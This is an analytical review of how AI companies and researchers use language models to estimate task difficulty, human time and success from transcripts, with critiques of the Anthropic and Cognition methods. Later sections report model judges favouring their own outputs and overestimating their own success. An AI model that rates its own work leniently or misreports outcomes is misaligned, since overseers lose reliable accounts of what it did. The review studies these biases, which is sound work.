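Anthropic used Claude to rate the difficulty of internal work before it published success rates by class. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Claude rated the complexity of each transcript from 1, for basic edits, to 5, for expert-level tasks that would take a human expert weeks or months. The average rose from 3.2 in February to 3.8 in August.

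The published examples suggest that the ratings tend to be too high for small tasks. Fixing Python import errors, where a program can't find a piece of code it needs, belongs to a group of tasks that averaged 3.2. A programmer can often fix such an error in minutes, so a rating above the midpoint is surprising on a scale whose top level means weeks or months. It looks like the compression seen when models estimate hours.

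Anthropic published two other measures that require no judgement of difficulty:

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |

A program can count actions and messages, so these figures are free of labelling errors. But they measure how Claude worked, and only indirectly what people asked for. A newer model might read more files and run more tests for the same request. A faster or more efficient model can have the opposite effect, as Anthropic notes about its agents' running time. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

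The counts also don't independently confirm the complexity ratings, because a labeller may rate a session as more complex when it contains more actions. Anthropic describes its usage data as more objective than the staff survey, which is true of the counts but less true of the ratings.

The work itself did change. The share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Together, these increases represent a shift of at most 31.5 percentage points, since one transcript can fall into several categories. For this shift alone to raise the average rating by 0.6, the new work would have to rate about 1.9 points higher than the work it replaced, a large gap on a five-point scale. The rest of the rise must come from other changes in the mix, harder tasks within each category, or higher ratings for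 the same tasks. The starting average may also have been unusually low, because Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and people tend to try a new tool on small jobs first.

Engineers in the interviews were very selective about what they delegated. They preferred to delegate work that was easy to check, low in stakes or boring, and one said they probably wouldn't bother with Claude for a task of less than ten minutes. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help wouldn't have happened otherwise. Nobody was going to do these tasks by hand, so an estimate of how long they would have taken a person doesn't correspond to any real duration.

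Ratings based on the whole session can also create apparent findings about the agent's behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. This may be right, but a session full of questions looks more complicated than one without them, so the labelling may account for some of the link. Anthropic separately cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

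### Hours estimated from finished conversations

The four classes and the five-point scale give only a vague idea of a task's size. Anthropic's November 2025 productivity study had Claude estimate it in hours. Claude read 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with AI. On average, the estimates implied that a task would take about 1.4 hours without AI and that using AI saved about 80% of that time. At the extreme, Claude estimated that users spent 11 minutes on curriculum development tasks that would have taken a professional 4.5 hours.

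For the first estimate, Anthropic gave Claude the whole transcript and prompted it to estimate how many hours "the tasks done by the Assistant" would take a competent professional with the necessary skills, tools and background information. Claude was therefore estimating the size of its own output, which can differ from what the user requested. If a teacher asks for a lesson plan and a newer model adds worksheets and a quiz, the estimate rises even though the request is the same.

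This wording is defensible in a study of productivity, because the value of the work depends on what Claude produced. It becomes a problem when the same estimate is used to measure difficulty. An attempt that breaks off early leaves little finished work to size, so a failed task may get a shorter estimate than a successful attempt at the same task. That would move failures into the shorter bands and raise the success rate for long tasks. A long, confused failure could instead get a longer estimate.

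To get from hours saved to national productivity, Anthropic matched the conversations to job tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. It then used a standard result in economics, Hulten's theorem, which adds up small efficiency gains according to their weight in the economy. In simplified form, the annual gain in labour productivity is

(1/10) × the sum over all tasks of (share of US wages) × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI).

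A task's share of wages is its occupation's share of the national wage bill multiplied by the fraction of the working week spent on the task. Dividing by ten spreads the gain over a decade, the time Anthropic assumes AI would take to reach the whole economy. Tasks that didn't appear in the sample count as zero. The result was 1.8% a year, which would roughly double the recent rate of US productivity growth. Anthropic stresses that this estimate isn't a forecast, because it holds the models' abilities fixed.

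Wages in this calculation come from government statistics, but Claude supplied the two time estimates and the share of the week that each task takes up. Errors in the time estimates can change the result substantially. If every task went five times faster with AI (a saving of 80%) but Claude's estimates of the human times were double the true values, the real speedup would be 2.5-fold and the estimate would fall from 1.8% to about 1.0% a year. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time. A 40% saving on every task would give about 0.6% a year.

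Some of the difference from the trials could come from work that doesn't appear in the conversation, such as checking and fixing Claude's answer. Anthropic acknowledges this and thinks its savings estimates are somewhat too high as a result. It also found that Claude sometimes gave implausible estimates, such as years for a programming task. To limit their effect, it took the median for each type of task before averaging.

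### The check against 1,000 software tickets

Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of human time in two ways. First, it reworded the prompt, for example replacing "skilled professional" with "employee with appropriate skills", and ran each version on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. Estimates from the different versions correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, where going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty.

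This shows that the estimates don't depend much on the exact wording but, as Anthropic itself says, it can't show that they are right. All the versions used the same transcripts, so if a polished answer led Claude to overestimate a task, it would probably do so under every wording.

For the other check, Anthropic used real times from 1,000 software tasks in the ticket systems of open-source projects. Developers had recorded an estimate before each task and then the time they spent on it. Claude received only the title and description of each ticket, except in one version, where it also received ten examples with their true times.

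| Estimates from | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are only slightly worse than the developers' own. This is fair for ranking tasks, and impressive given that the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took. But Claude was much worse at estimating the size of the differences between tasks. Squaring the log-scale correlations shows that, in a straight-line fit, the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in actual times and Claude's for about 21%.

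Claude's estimates also varied far less than the developers' and tended to be too high. Anthropic rightly concludes that real tasks probably differ in length more than its results show and may be slightly shorter on average. Giving Claude ten examples with true times barely helped and made its ranking of the tasks worse. Other experiments have tested how well models estimate time under different conditions, but this one is Anthropic's main evidence for its own figures.

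However, the ticket test is evidence about a different procedure. Claude saw a request without a solution in that test, but in the study it saw the whole conversation, including its own work. The ticket prompt also called for only a number, while the study's prompt called for a few sentences of reasoning first. The tickets were all software tasks, while the study's conversations included legal, teaching and management work.

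These differences could make the study's estimates better or worse than the test suggests. A full conversation contains details that a ticket leaves out, and a little reasoning may help. But an outcome influences a label mainly when Claude sees the attempt. Claude never saw one in the ticket test, so the test couldn't detect whether seeing one distorts the estimate. The test also didn't cover the estimates of time spent with AI, which are one of the two inputs to every calculated saving.

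### Adding Claude's judgement of success

The November study counted a task as sped up even if Claude had done it badly. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, addressed this by having Claude judge success as well. From one week in November 2025, they analysed a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude.

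| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated human time | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |

Appel and colleagues report an average Claude.ai task more than twice as long as the 1.4 hours in the productivity study, even though they changed the prompts only minimally. A likely explanation is that the earlier study averaged medians, which reduced the effect of extreme estimates, while the later figure may be a plain average. It is less likely that people started bringing tasks twice as long. A company could publish either number as the typical length of a task.

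Discounting the time savings by the success rate cut the productivity estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. Multiplying 1.8 by the 67% success rate for Claude.ai also gives about 1.2, so if Claude judges success too leniently, the estimate will be too high by almost the same proportion. If the true success rate were 57%, the estimate would be about 1.0.

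The discount assumes that a failed attempt neither saves nor wastes time. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with Claude, and one user in three spends 12 minutes on a failed attempt and then does the task by hand. The average time is about 32 minutes, so the speedup is a little under twofold, and the productivity estimate would be about 0.7 points. Appel and colleagues say there are other ways to adjust for reliability, and that scaling by the success rate makes sense if workers use AI only on the parts of a task where it works. They also tried a model in which slow tasks hold up the rest of a job. With fairly strong bottlenecks and the success discount, the estimates were 0.8 points for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API.

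The starting figure of 1.8 in this second analysis doesn't independently confirm the first, because Appel and colleagues chose a threshold that reproduced the earlier result, and chose it for that reason. They kept only tasks with at least 200 conversations. A sample of a million conversations includes many more rare tasks, and counting all of them would have raised the estimate to roughly 5 points a year. The threshold is defensible because it is close to the first study's cut-off as a share of the sample, but it changes the estimate far more than the success discount does.

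The researchers compared the success classifier with a person's ratings on a small set of conversations in which users had given feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They kept a simple classifier because it matched the human ratings better than an elaborate one. They say they tested mainly for "directional accuracy" and caution against treating any of the measures as exact.

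That standard is enough for some comparisons. Claude judged that it had succeeded at 78% of requests for help with personal life and 61% of software requests, and an error of a few points wouldn't reverse the order. It isn't enough to support an absolute figure such as 67%, or a change of a few points between reports.

Appel and colleagues also had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's messages, and how many for Claude's replies. The estimates for users' messages have some external support, since occupations whose tasks drew more sophisticated messages employ more people with degrees. But both estimates averaged 12.2 years, and their correlation across countries was 0.925. The researchers conclude that people who write in a sophisticated way get sophisticated answers. This is plausible, since Claude adapts to its users. But when a labeller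 sees both sides of a conversation, the content of one might also influence the rating of the other. Rating the messages with the replies removed would show how large this effect is.

### Why the 50% point is 19 hours on one platform and 3.5 on the other

Appel and colleagues used the success label and estimated human time for each conversation to calculate how success falls as tasks get longer. In the API data, the success rate dropped from around 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for those over five hours, and a straight line through the data crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai the decline was much slower, and the extrapolated line reached 50% at about 19 hours.

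Appel and colleagues think the difference may arise because users on Claude.ai can correct Claude step by step. Each API record contains only one request and one reply, even when they came from the middle of a longer exchange. If Claude solved the problem in a later reply, the judge would still rate only the unfinished part.

Claude's rating of a conversation also includes the user's work. If someone spends an afternoon guiding Claude through a large analysis, Claude rates the size of the whole analysis and counts it as one long success. The same analysis through the API might appear as thirty short records, some of them failures. So the conversation and API figures describe different units of work, and neither measures what Claude can do alone on a task of a given length.

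Users also choose which tasks to give Claude. API customers pick tasks that suit automation, and people on the chat site pick tasks that benefit from back-and-forth. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rates overstate how often Claude would succeed at a random task. METR avoids this problem in its time horizons by giving every model the same tasks. Appel and colleagues add that a better model might show no improvement in their chart, because people might respond by giving it harder versions of the same tasks. This could also hide progress in the four-class chart.

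The crossing points are also sensitive to grading errors. If the Claude.ai line passes near the averages of 3.1 hours and 67%, it falls by only about one percentage point per hour. A judge that overrated success by five percentage points at every task length would then have moved the crossing from about 14 hours to 19. The API line is steeper, so the same error would shift its crossing by only about an hour and a half.

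The 3.5-hour figure also depends on how the researchers weighted the tasks. API records had an average estimated human time of 1.7 hours and a success rate of 49%, yet the line crosses 50% only at 3.5 hours. This is probably because each point on the line represents a type of task, so rare types count as much as common ones. A calculation from individual records would probably give a shorter time.

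### Success backed by tests and commits

Anthropic used a stricter standard in its June 2026 study of expertise, which covers Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. One classifier first used the transcript to classify whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded, failed, or had no clear goal. Another checked for hard evidence, such as passing tests, code the user had committed to the project, or an explicit statement from the user that the work was right. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if the first classifier labeled it successful and the second found at least one piece of hard evidence.

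The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached at least partial success 89% of the time and verified success 34% of the time. For people in other occupations, the figures were 88% and 29%.

The lower figure can miss real successes, because a session in which Claude explains how a program works may succeed completely and leave no test or commit behind. Open-ended work probably leaves such evidence less often than bug fixes do, so a chart of verified success by difficulty class would understate success in the hardest class. Managers had the highest verified success rate of any large occupational group, slightly above software engineers, but Anthropic notes that this may partly be because managers are more likely to say when they have got what they wanted.

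The evidence also comes from the transcript, and Claude may have produced some of it. If Claude writes both the code and the tests, a passing test shows only that the two agree. A commit is better evidence when a person decided to make it, although that person may later discard the code. Anthropic says it can't see what happens to the code after a session. Even so, requiring tests, commits or confirmation makes Claude less likely to rate a task as successful just because the transcript ends with a confident summary.

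The study's main finding is that people with more expertise in the subject succeed more often. The verified success rate was 15% in sessions Claude rated as novice and 28% to 33% in those it rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, so that differences in task choice wouldn't explain the gap.

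Even with these comparisons, the expertise ratings may be circular. Claude rated expertise from the whole transcript, and one of the signals was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. A competent user can seem less expert when a session goes badly, so rated expertise could rise with success regardless of what the user knew beforehand. The stricter success standard doesn't fix this, because the error is in the expertise rating. Rating expertise from only the user's first message would help.

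To measure the size of tasks, Claude estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and Anthropic calibrated these estimates against a public set of real job postings. The average estimated value rose by 27% between October and April. Anthropic calls the estimates coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time. The calibration ties them to what people have offered to pay, while the five-point complexity scale has no such outside reference. Claude could still price the same request higher when a newer agent has done more work for it.

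### How far Anthropic's caveats reach

Anthropic publishes many warnings about these figures, mostly about ordinary measurement problems. The note on the four-class chart covers changes in workload, and the Economic Index covers how users select tasks. The productivity study says that Claude's estimates add "a significant source of noise" and that nobody has validated them on real conversations. Random errors in estimated hours partly cancel over 100,000 conversations, but a larger sample does not remove errors that depend on how well Claude did.

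Appel and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify conversations, whereas the previous Economic Index had used Sonnet 4. They say that changing the model can change the classifications, but that the effects tend to be modest. They also report that the share of Claude.ai conversations in which people worked with Claude collaboratively, rather than handing tasks over, rose by five percentage points to 52%, and suggest that new product features may have contributed. Even a modest effect from the change of model could account for some of that rise. Classifying the November conversations with Sonnet 4 would show how much.

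Anthropic measured the direction of error in one set of Claude's labels, those for human involvement in agents' actions. When people checked these labels, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore describes its estimates of human involvement, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, as upper bounds. Checking the success labels in the same way would show whether 76% is more likely to be too high or too low.

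Anthropic comes closest to acknowledging the underlying problem in the expertise study, where it says that all its classifications depend on a model's reading of the transcript. It compared some labels with automatic records and found, for instance, that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. This is an external check on the type of work, but not on its difficulty or success. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, but a majority is a low standard, and the same transcript could bias that model in the same way.

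Anthropic adds that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. This is a serious objection to hiring strangers to read transcripts. It is much weaker for the four-class chart, because the people who delegated those tasks work at Anthropic. They know what they asked for and can check whether the fix kept working.

None of these caveats covers the possibility that Claude's performance on a task affects how difficult Claude later says the task was. Anthropic could test this without human labels by classifying the same sessions twice, once from the engineer's opening request and once from the full transcript. If solved sessions moved between classes differently from failed ones, Anthropic could report the open-ended success rate under both sets of labels. Requests too vague to classify would need an engineer's judgement, ideally recorded before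 Claude starts work.

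## Experiments on how well models judge difficulty

Researchers outside these companies have tested how well models judge difficulty, using tasks whose difficulty is already known. Exam boards record how many candidates got each question right, and programming websites record how many submitted solutions worked, so a researcher can have a model label the difficulty of the same tasks and count its mistakes. In most of these experiments, the model read just the task, or sometimes the task and its correct answer. In a few, it read the record of a finished session, as in the companies' own reports.

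### Known difficulty on exams and programming puzzles

Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the difficulty of 1,825 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website that rates its problems as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4o read only each problem's description, and its labels matched LeetCode's for 37.75% of the problems. Of the 385 hard problems, it labelled 321 easy, 43 medium and only 21 hard. The other 1,440 problems are all easy or medium, so giving every problem the more common of those two labels would have been more accurate, matching LeetCode's label at least 39% of the time.

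For comparison, Tabib and Deedar trained a conventional statistical model, which got 86% right. It relied most on the largest input a solution has to handle and the share of submitted solutions that pass. They conclude that GPT-4o tends to overlook such numbers, but they had removed or reworded those numbers in the descriptions they gave it. The pass rate also directly reflects how hard people found the problem, so the statistical model was given part of the answer. The input limit is a fairer clue, since a method that works quickly on a hundred items may be far too slow on a million. The missing or reworded limits probably explain part of GPT-4o's errors.

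GPT-4o also wrote 385 new problems that it was instructed to make hard, then labelled 384 of them medium. Tabib and Deedar take this as a sign that its standard for "hard" is unstable. But nobody measured how hard the new problems are, so medium may be the right label.

More capable models don't necessarily label better. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a US college admission test. The prompt included the correct answer and an explanation of it. On a test set of 217 questions, two newer OpenAI models did much worse than the older GPT-4.1:

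| Labeller | Labels correct | Hard questions labelled hard | Hard questions labelled easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (best setting) | 62% | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 0% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 5% | 57% |

GPT-5 labelled all of the easy questions and 89% of the medium ones as easy. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that finds the questions trivial can't tell where students will struggle. Two of their other results fit this explanation. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 50% when its reasoning was set to the minimum and, in a separate run, from 38% to 49% when the prompt told it to act as a weak student.

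These error rates show what could happen when a company upgrades its labeller. Suppose there are 100 tasks in each class, and the labeller's mistakes don't depend on whether the solver succeeded:

| Class | True success rate | Rate with GPT-4.1's labels | Rate with GPT-5.4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 83% | 65% |
| Medium | 60% | 59% | 38% |
| Hard | 30% | 36% | 41% |

With the same solver and tasks, switching to the newer labeller lowers two of the rates by about 20 points. The rate for hard tasks rises, but GPT-5.4 would label only about seven of the 300 tasks as hard.

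The same weakness appears across many models and subjects. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested more than 20 models on four exams, again with the correct answer in the prompt. The average rank correlation between the models' estimates and the difficulty students experienced was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the US medical licensing exam to 0.41 on college admission maths. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 0.44, and GPT-5 had 0.34. The estimates also clustered in a narrow range towards the easy end and were too low on average.

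Li and colleagues found that the models agreed with each other more than with the students' results. A company that checks its difficulty labels with a rival's model could therefore be reassured by agreement on labels that are wrong. The models make similar errors because many of the same questions are easy for them. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models.

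*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a similar result from Brazil, where ten models underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-question national exam.

In *QuantumBench*, by contrast, GPT-5-chat-latest overestimated difficulty. Three researchers in quantum science rated 769 undergraduate-level questions for difficulty and for the expertise needed to understand them, from high school level to PhD level. The benchmark uses the median of their ratings. The model rated the questions themselves, not attempts at them, and gave higher ratings than the researchers on both scales. The paper suggests that long descriptions and numerous equations made elementary questions look advanced. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, for example by shortening the questions and having the model rate them again.

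Differences in how difficulty was measured may explain much of the contrast. The admission and medical exams base difficulty on students' results, while QuantumBench uses the opinions of specialists, who may find undergraduate questions easier than undergraduates do. A model's ratings could therefore be higher than the specialists' ratings but lower than the difficulty measured from students' results.

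Models seem to hold more information about difficulty than their labels express. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models. The probes, which are simple formulas that predict a value from a model's internal activity, could recover human difficulty ratings for maths and programming problems, even though models do badly when asked for such ratings directly. Training on human labels also helped in the admission test experiment, where ConvBERT, a much smaller and older language model, did about as well as GPT-4.1 after training on roughly 1,000 of the labelled questions.

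### Whether models rate as hard what they get wrong

Li and colleagues' results suggest that current models' difficulty ratings are only weakly related to which tasks they can't do. The researchers had each model answer the exam questions without seeing the answers, then checked whether it had given higher difficulty ratings to the questions it got wrong. The average AUC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

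*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, had models rate the difficulty of tasks from 1 to 10 without solving them. The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but among the rest, their ratings barely predicted their own success.

This is reassuring about one form of circularity, since a model can't base its difficulty ratings on its own limits if it can't predict them. However, GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.67 on average and 0.73 on an English reading exam, so the link between a model's ratings and its own failures may strengthen as models improve. Some link is harmless, since even a perfectly accurate labeller would have an AUC above 0.5 because models tend to fail more often on questions that people find hard.

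### A model's own running time

The main experiment in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* used 68 short tasks, from printing a greeting to writing a program that searches text for patterns. Before each task, the model estimated how many seconds it would need. On average, GPT-4o's estimates were about four times too long and GPT-5's about seven times. Two smaller open-weight models typically underestimated the time.

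These factors can't be used to correct estimates of human time, because a model's running time is a different quantity. It depends on the hardware, the network and how many other people are using the service, none of which is in the prompt. Human time depends on the task and the person, and the text that models learn from has many examples of how long tasks take people. GPT-5 often predicted durations on a human scale for tasks it finished in seconds, so an estimate far too long for GPT-5 might be reasonable for a person.

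The experiment's evidence about surface cues is more relevant to human time. In 11 pairs of tasks, the one with the higher complexity rating finished sooner. In one pair, writing code for a cache (a store of recently used data) took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle with a lower rating took 10.1. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two of the 11 pairs (18%), which suggests that it went by how complex the tasks sounded. A labeller that judged human time the same way would overestimate the time needed for an elaborate request with a quick solution and underestimate it for a plain request that takes two days.

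The evidence for this is weak. Guessing would produce a score as low as GPT-5's about 3% of the time, but the experiment tested four models. If all four were guessing, the chance that at least one would score that low is about one in eight. The other three scored between 45% and 55%. Some of the pairs also differed by less than a second.

### Hours estimated from finished sessions

Cognition sells Devin, an agent that does programming work, and wanted to tell customers how many hours of engineering each session replaced. Its paper *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes how another agent estimates this. After a session, that agent reads the user's messages, Devin's actions and the resulting code. It decides whether the session produced anything useful, then estimates how long an engineer would have taken to produce the same output.

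To test the system, Cognition asked Devin users to estimate how long their own sessions would have taken without Devin. Across 233 sessions, the agent's estimates had a log-scale correlation of 0.74 with the users' estimates, and about half were within a factor of two. In Anthropic's ticket test, where Claude saw only a title and a description, the correlation was 0.46.

Cognition attributes the difference to the richer information, and its own comparisons support this. The number of changed lines explained only 27% of the variation in users' estimates. An agent that saw only Devin's edits did better than the line count, but worse than one that saw the whole session. Investigation and diagnosis take time and may leave little trace in the code.

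But the two correlations compare the estimates with different things. The developers in Anthropic's ticket data had recorded the time they spent, while Cognition's users were guessing how long work they never did would have taken. Both the users and the agent making the estimates had also seen Devin's finished session. If an elegant solution makes a task look quick in hindsight, the users and the agent could both underestimate the time, and the correlation would not reveal the error.

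Cognition is also measuring the value of its own product. It acknowledges that users in its video interviews knew who they were talking to, which might have biased them. The agent's original estimates were about half as long as the users', so Cognition roughly doubles them. If users exaggerate how much time Devin saves, this correction carries the exaggeration into every customer's estimates. Cognition doesn't say which sessions it used to fit the correction. If it used the same 233, the correction would automatically remove the average bias on them, and fresh sessions would be a better test. In Cognition's favour, the users' own estimates still add up to 1.4 times the corrected total.

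A smaller study found the opposite bias. METR (2026) had GPT-5 estimate human time from shortened transcripts of its staff's Claude Code sessions and compared the results with 34 human estimates. The log-scale correlation was 0.83, but GPT-5's estimates were typically off by a factor of two to three, and most were too long. With so few sessions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 0.9, so METR's method isn't clearly better than Cognition's. The difference in bias matters more in practice, because doubling the estimates, as Cognition does, would have made METR's less accurate.

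Neither system's estimates could be used to sort tasks into time bands for measuring success rates, because METR's prompt assigns zero minutes to failed work and Cognition discards unproductive sessions before estimating hours. Both choices make sense for measuring time saved, since a failed session saves none. But if a company sorted tasks by these estimates, most failures would be missing from their proper bands, and the success rate in every band would approach 100%.

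Cognition told the agent to consider the path a person would have taken and to discount Devin's detours, retries and unnecessary reports, a precaution that would also help with difficulty labels. The instruction should make the estimate depend less on how smoothly the session went, although Cognition doesn't report what difference it made.

### The effect of seeing the solution

No study seems to have isolated how seeing a solution changes a difficulty label. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues put the correct answer in their difficulty prompts but didn't compare the resulting labels with labels given without the answer. Cognition varied how much of a session the agent saw, but not whether the session had succeeded.

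The closest experiment measured confidence instead of difficulty. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems that require changes to several files. They asked each model for the chance that an agent built on the same model would solve a task. One estimate came before the attempt, when the model could read the code but not run it. Another came after the model had seen the proposed fix. The AUC shows how well each estimate separated successes from failures:

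| Model | True success rate | Average estimate after seeing the fix | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models did slightly worse after seeing the fix, although differences of this size could easily arise by chance with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix distracts the model from what made the task hard. In one example, the model gave a 45% chance of success before seeing the fix because the task depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy piece of code, but the fix failed.

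If difficulty labels are affected in the same way, a plausible fix would make a task look easier whether or not it worked. The labels would be too low, but the error would depend little on the outcome. But the transcripts that companies label contain stronger clues about the outcome, such as a user's complaint that the program still crashes.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through the attempts. Confidence fell over the course of 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, by similar amounts in successes and failures. Difficulty labels could similarly rise with session length.

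Seeing the work doesn't always make a model's judgement worse. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. All eight models judged their performance more accurately afterwards than beforehand, though they still tended to overestimate how much they had completed. The difference may be that an agent can often see whether an object is in the right place, while a fault in code can stay hidden until somebody runs the right test.

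Models can misjudge whether a task was possible even when they have a full record of the attempt. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models complete records of agents using computers, including screenshots. The best judge scored 94 out of 100 at recognising completed steps, close to the human score of 98, but it scored 62 at recognising whether a step was feasible, where people scored 92. It called about 5% of steps infeasible, while people called 15% infeasible. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* points out that a task can appear difficult because its environment rules out a solution. A labeller that misses this will count an impossible task as a fair test that the solver failed.

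Researchers could test the effect of the outcome directly with existing data. On public benchmarks, many agents have attempted the same tasks, and automatic tests have decided which attempts succeeded. A labeller could read one successful and one failed attempt at each task, in separate conversations, and estimate each time how long the task would take a human. Because the task is the same, any consistent difference between the estimates would have to come from the attempts. Choosing attempts of similar length would show whether the outcome itself affects the estimates or only the amount of work does.

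### From a good ranking to a wrong time band

Most of these experiments report correlations, which are weak evidence of whether a labeller gets the number of hours right. Epoch AI had three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, estimate the human time for 7,524 accepted code changes to OpenAI's Codex project. The models saw each change's description and a sample of the code. Their estimates correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.98 on a log scale, but for the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If one model estimates three hours and another seven and a half, OpenAI's bands would put the task in two different classes. Epoch AI had no human timings to check which model was closest.

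Using the middle estimate for each change, Epoch AI found that on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, a core contributor produced work that would take an unaided engineer at least 24 hours. On 25% of days, the estimate was at least 12 hours. If the true times were double the estimates, the 24-hour figure would rise from 8% to 25%, but the ranking of the changes would stay the same.

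Improving the ranking can make calibration worse. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, letting the open-weight model Qwen3-8B reason before answering raised the correlation between its estimated and actual running times from 0.03 to 0.44, but its typical estimate fell from 78% of the true time to 59%. In Wang and colleagues' admission test experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranked the questions about equally well, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.46. But GPT-4o was the best GPT model at identifying hard questions under default settings, and GPT-5 identified none.

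Asking a model to compare tasks doesn't solve this problem. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model's comparisons of two questions matched human judgement better than its scores for single questions. Comparisons can rank tasks well, but a company would still need measured times for some of the tasks to know where four hours falls in the ranking.

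A labeller with no average bias can still put most of the tasks in a band there by mistake. About half of Cognition's corrected estimates were within a factor of two of the users' estimates, and a band such as four to eight hours spans a factor of two. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, only about a quarter of the tasks labelled four to eight hours would belong there. Roughly a third would take less than two hours or more than 16.

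Errors like these largely cancel when Cognition adds up hours over thousands of sessions, but they may not cancel in a success rate. If short tasks greatly outnumber long ones, short tasks misplaced in the long bands will inflate the success rate there, just as random errors inflate the rate for a small open-ended class.

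## Experiments on whether model judges favour their own work

Success labels may also be biased. In Anthropic's reports, a Claude model judges whether Claude's sessions succeeded, and a judge may favour its own output over equally good output from others, which researchers call self-preference. Family preference is the same bias towards output from other models made by the judge's developer.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave an early demonstration in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then read pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. The models tended to rate their own summaries as better. When asked to pick out its own summary, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

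Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%, and found that the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it tended to favour them. They acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The order of the two summaries also affected the judgements. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time, so the researchers averaged over both orders to cancel this effect.

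### Better answers and harder questions

A model may prefer its own answer simply because the answer is better. If a model writes the better answer 70% of the time and always judges correctly, it will choose its own answer 70% of the time without any bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Surface* that the usual measure of bias, the gap between the scores a judge gives its own answers and those it gives other models' answers, also reflects differences in quality. They propose comparing the judge's scores with "gold judgments" that stand in for the true quality.

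Other researchers count only the cases where the judge's own answer is worse. But a question the judge got wrong is probably hard for it, so it is also likely to misjudge other answers to that question. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, and the count will include those guesses as self-preference.

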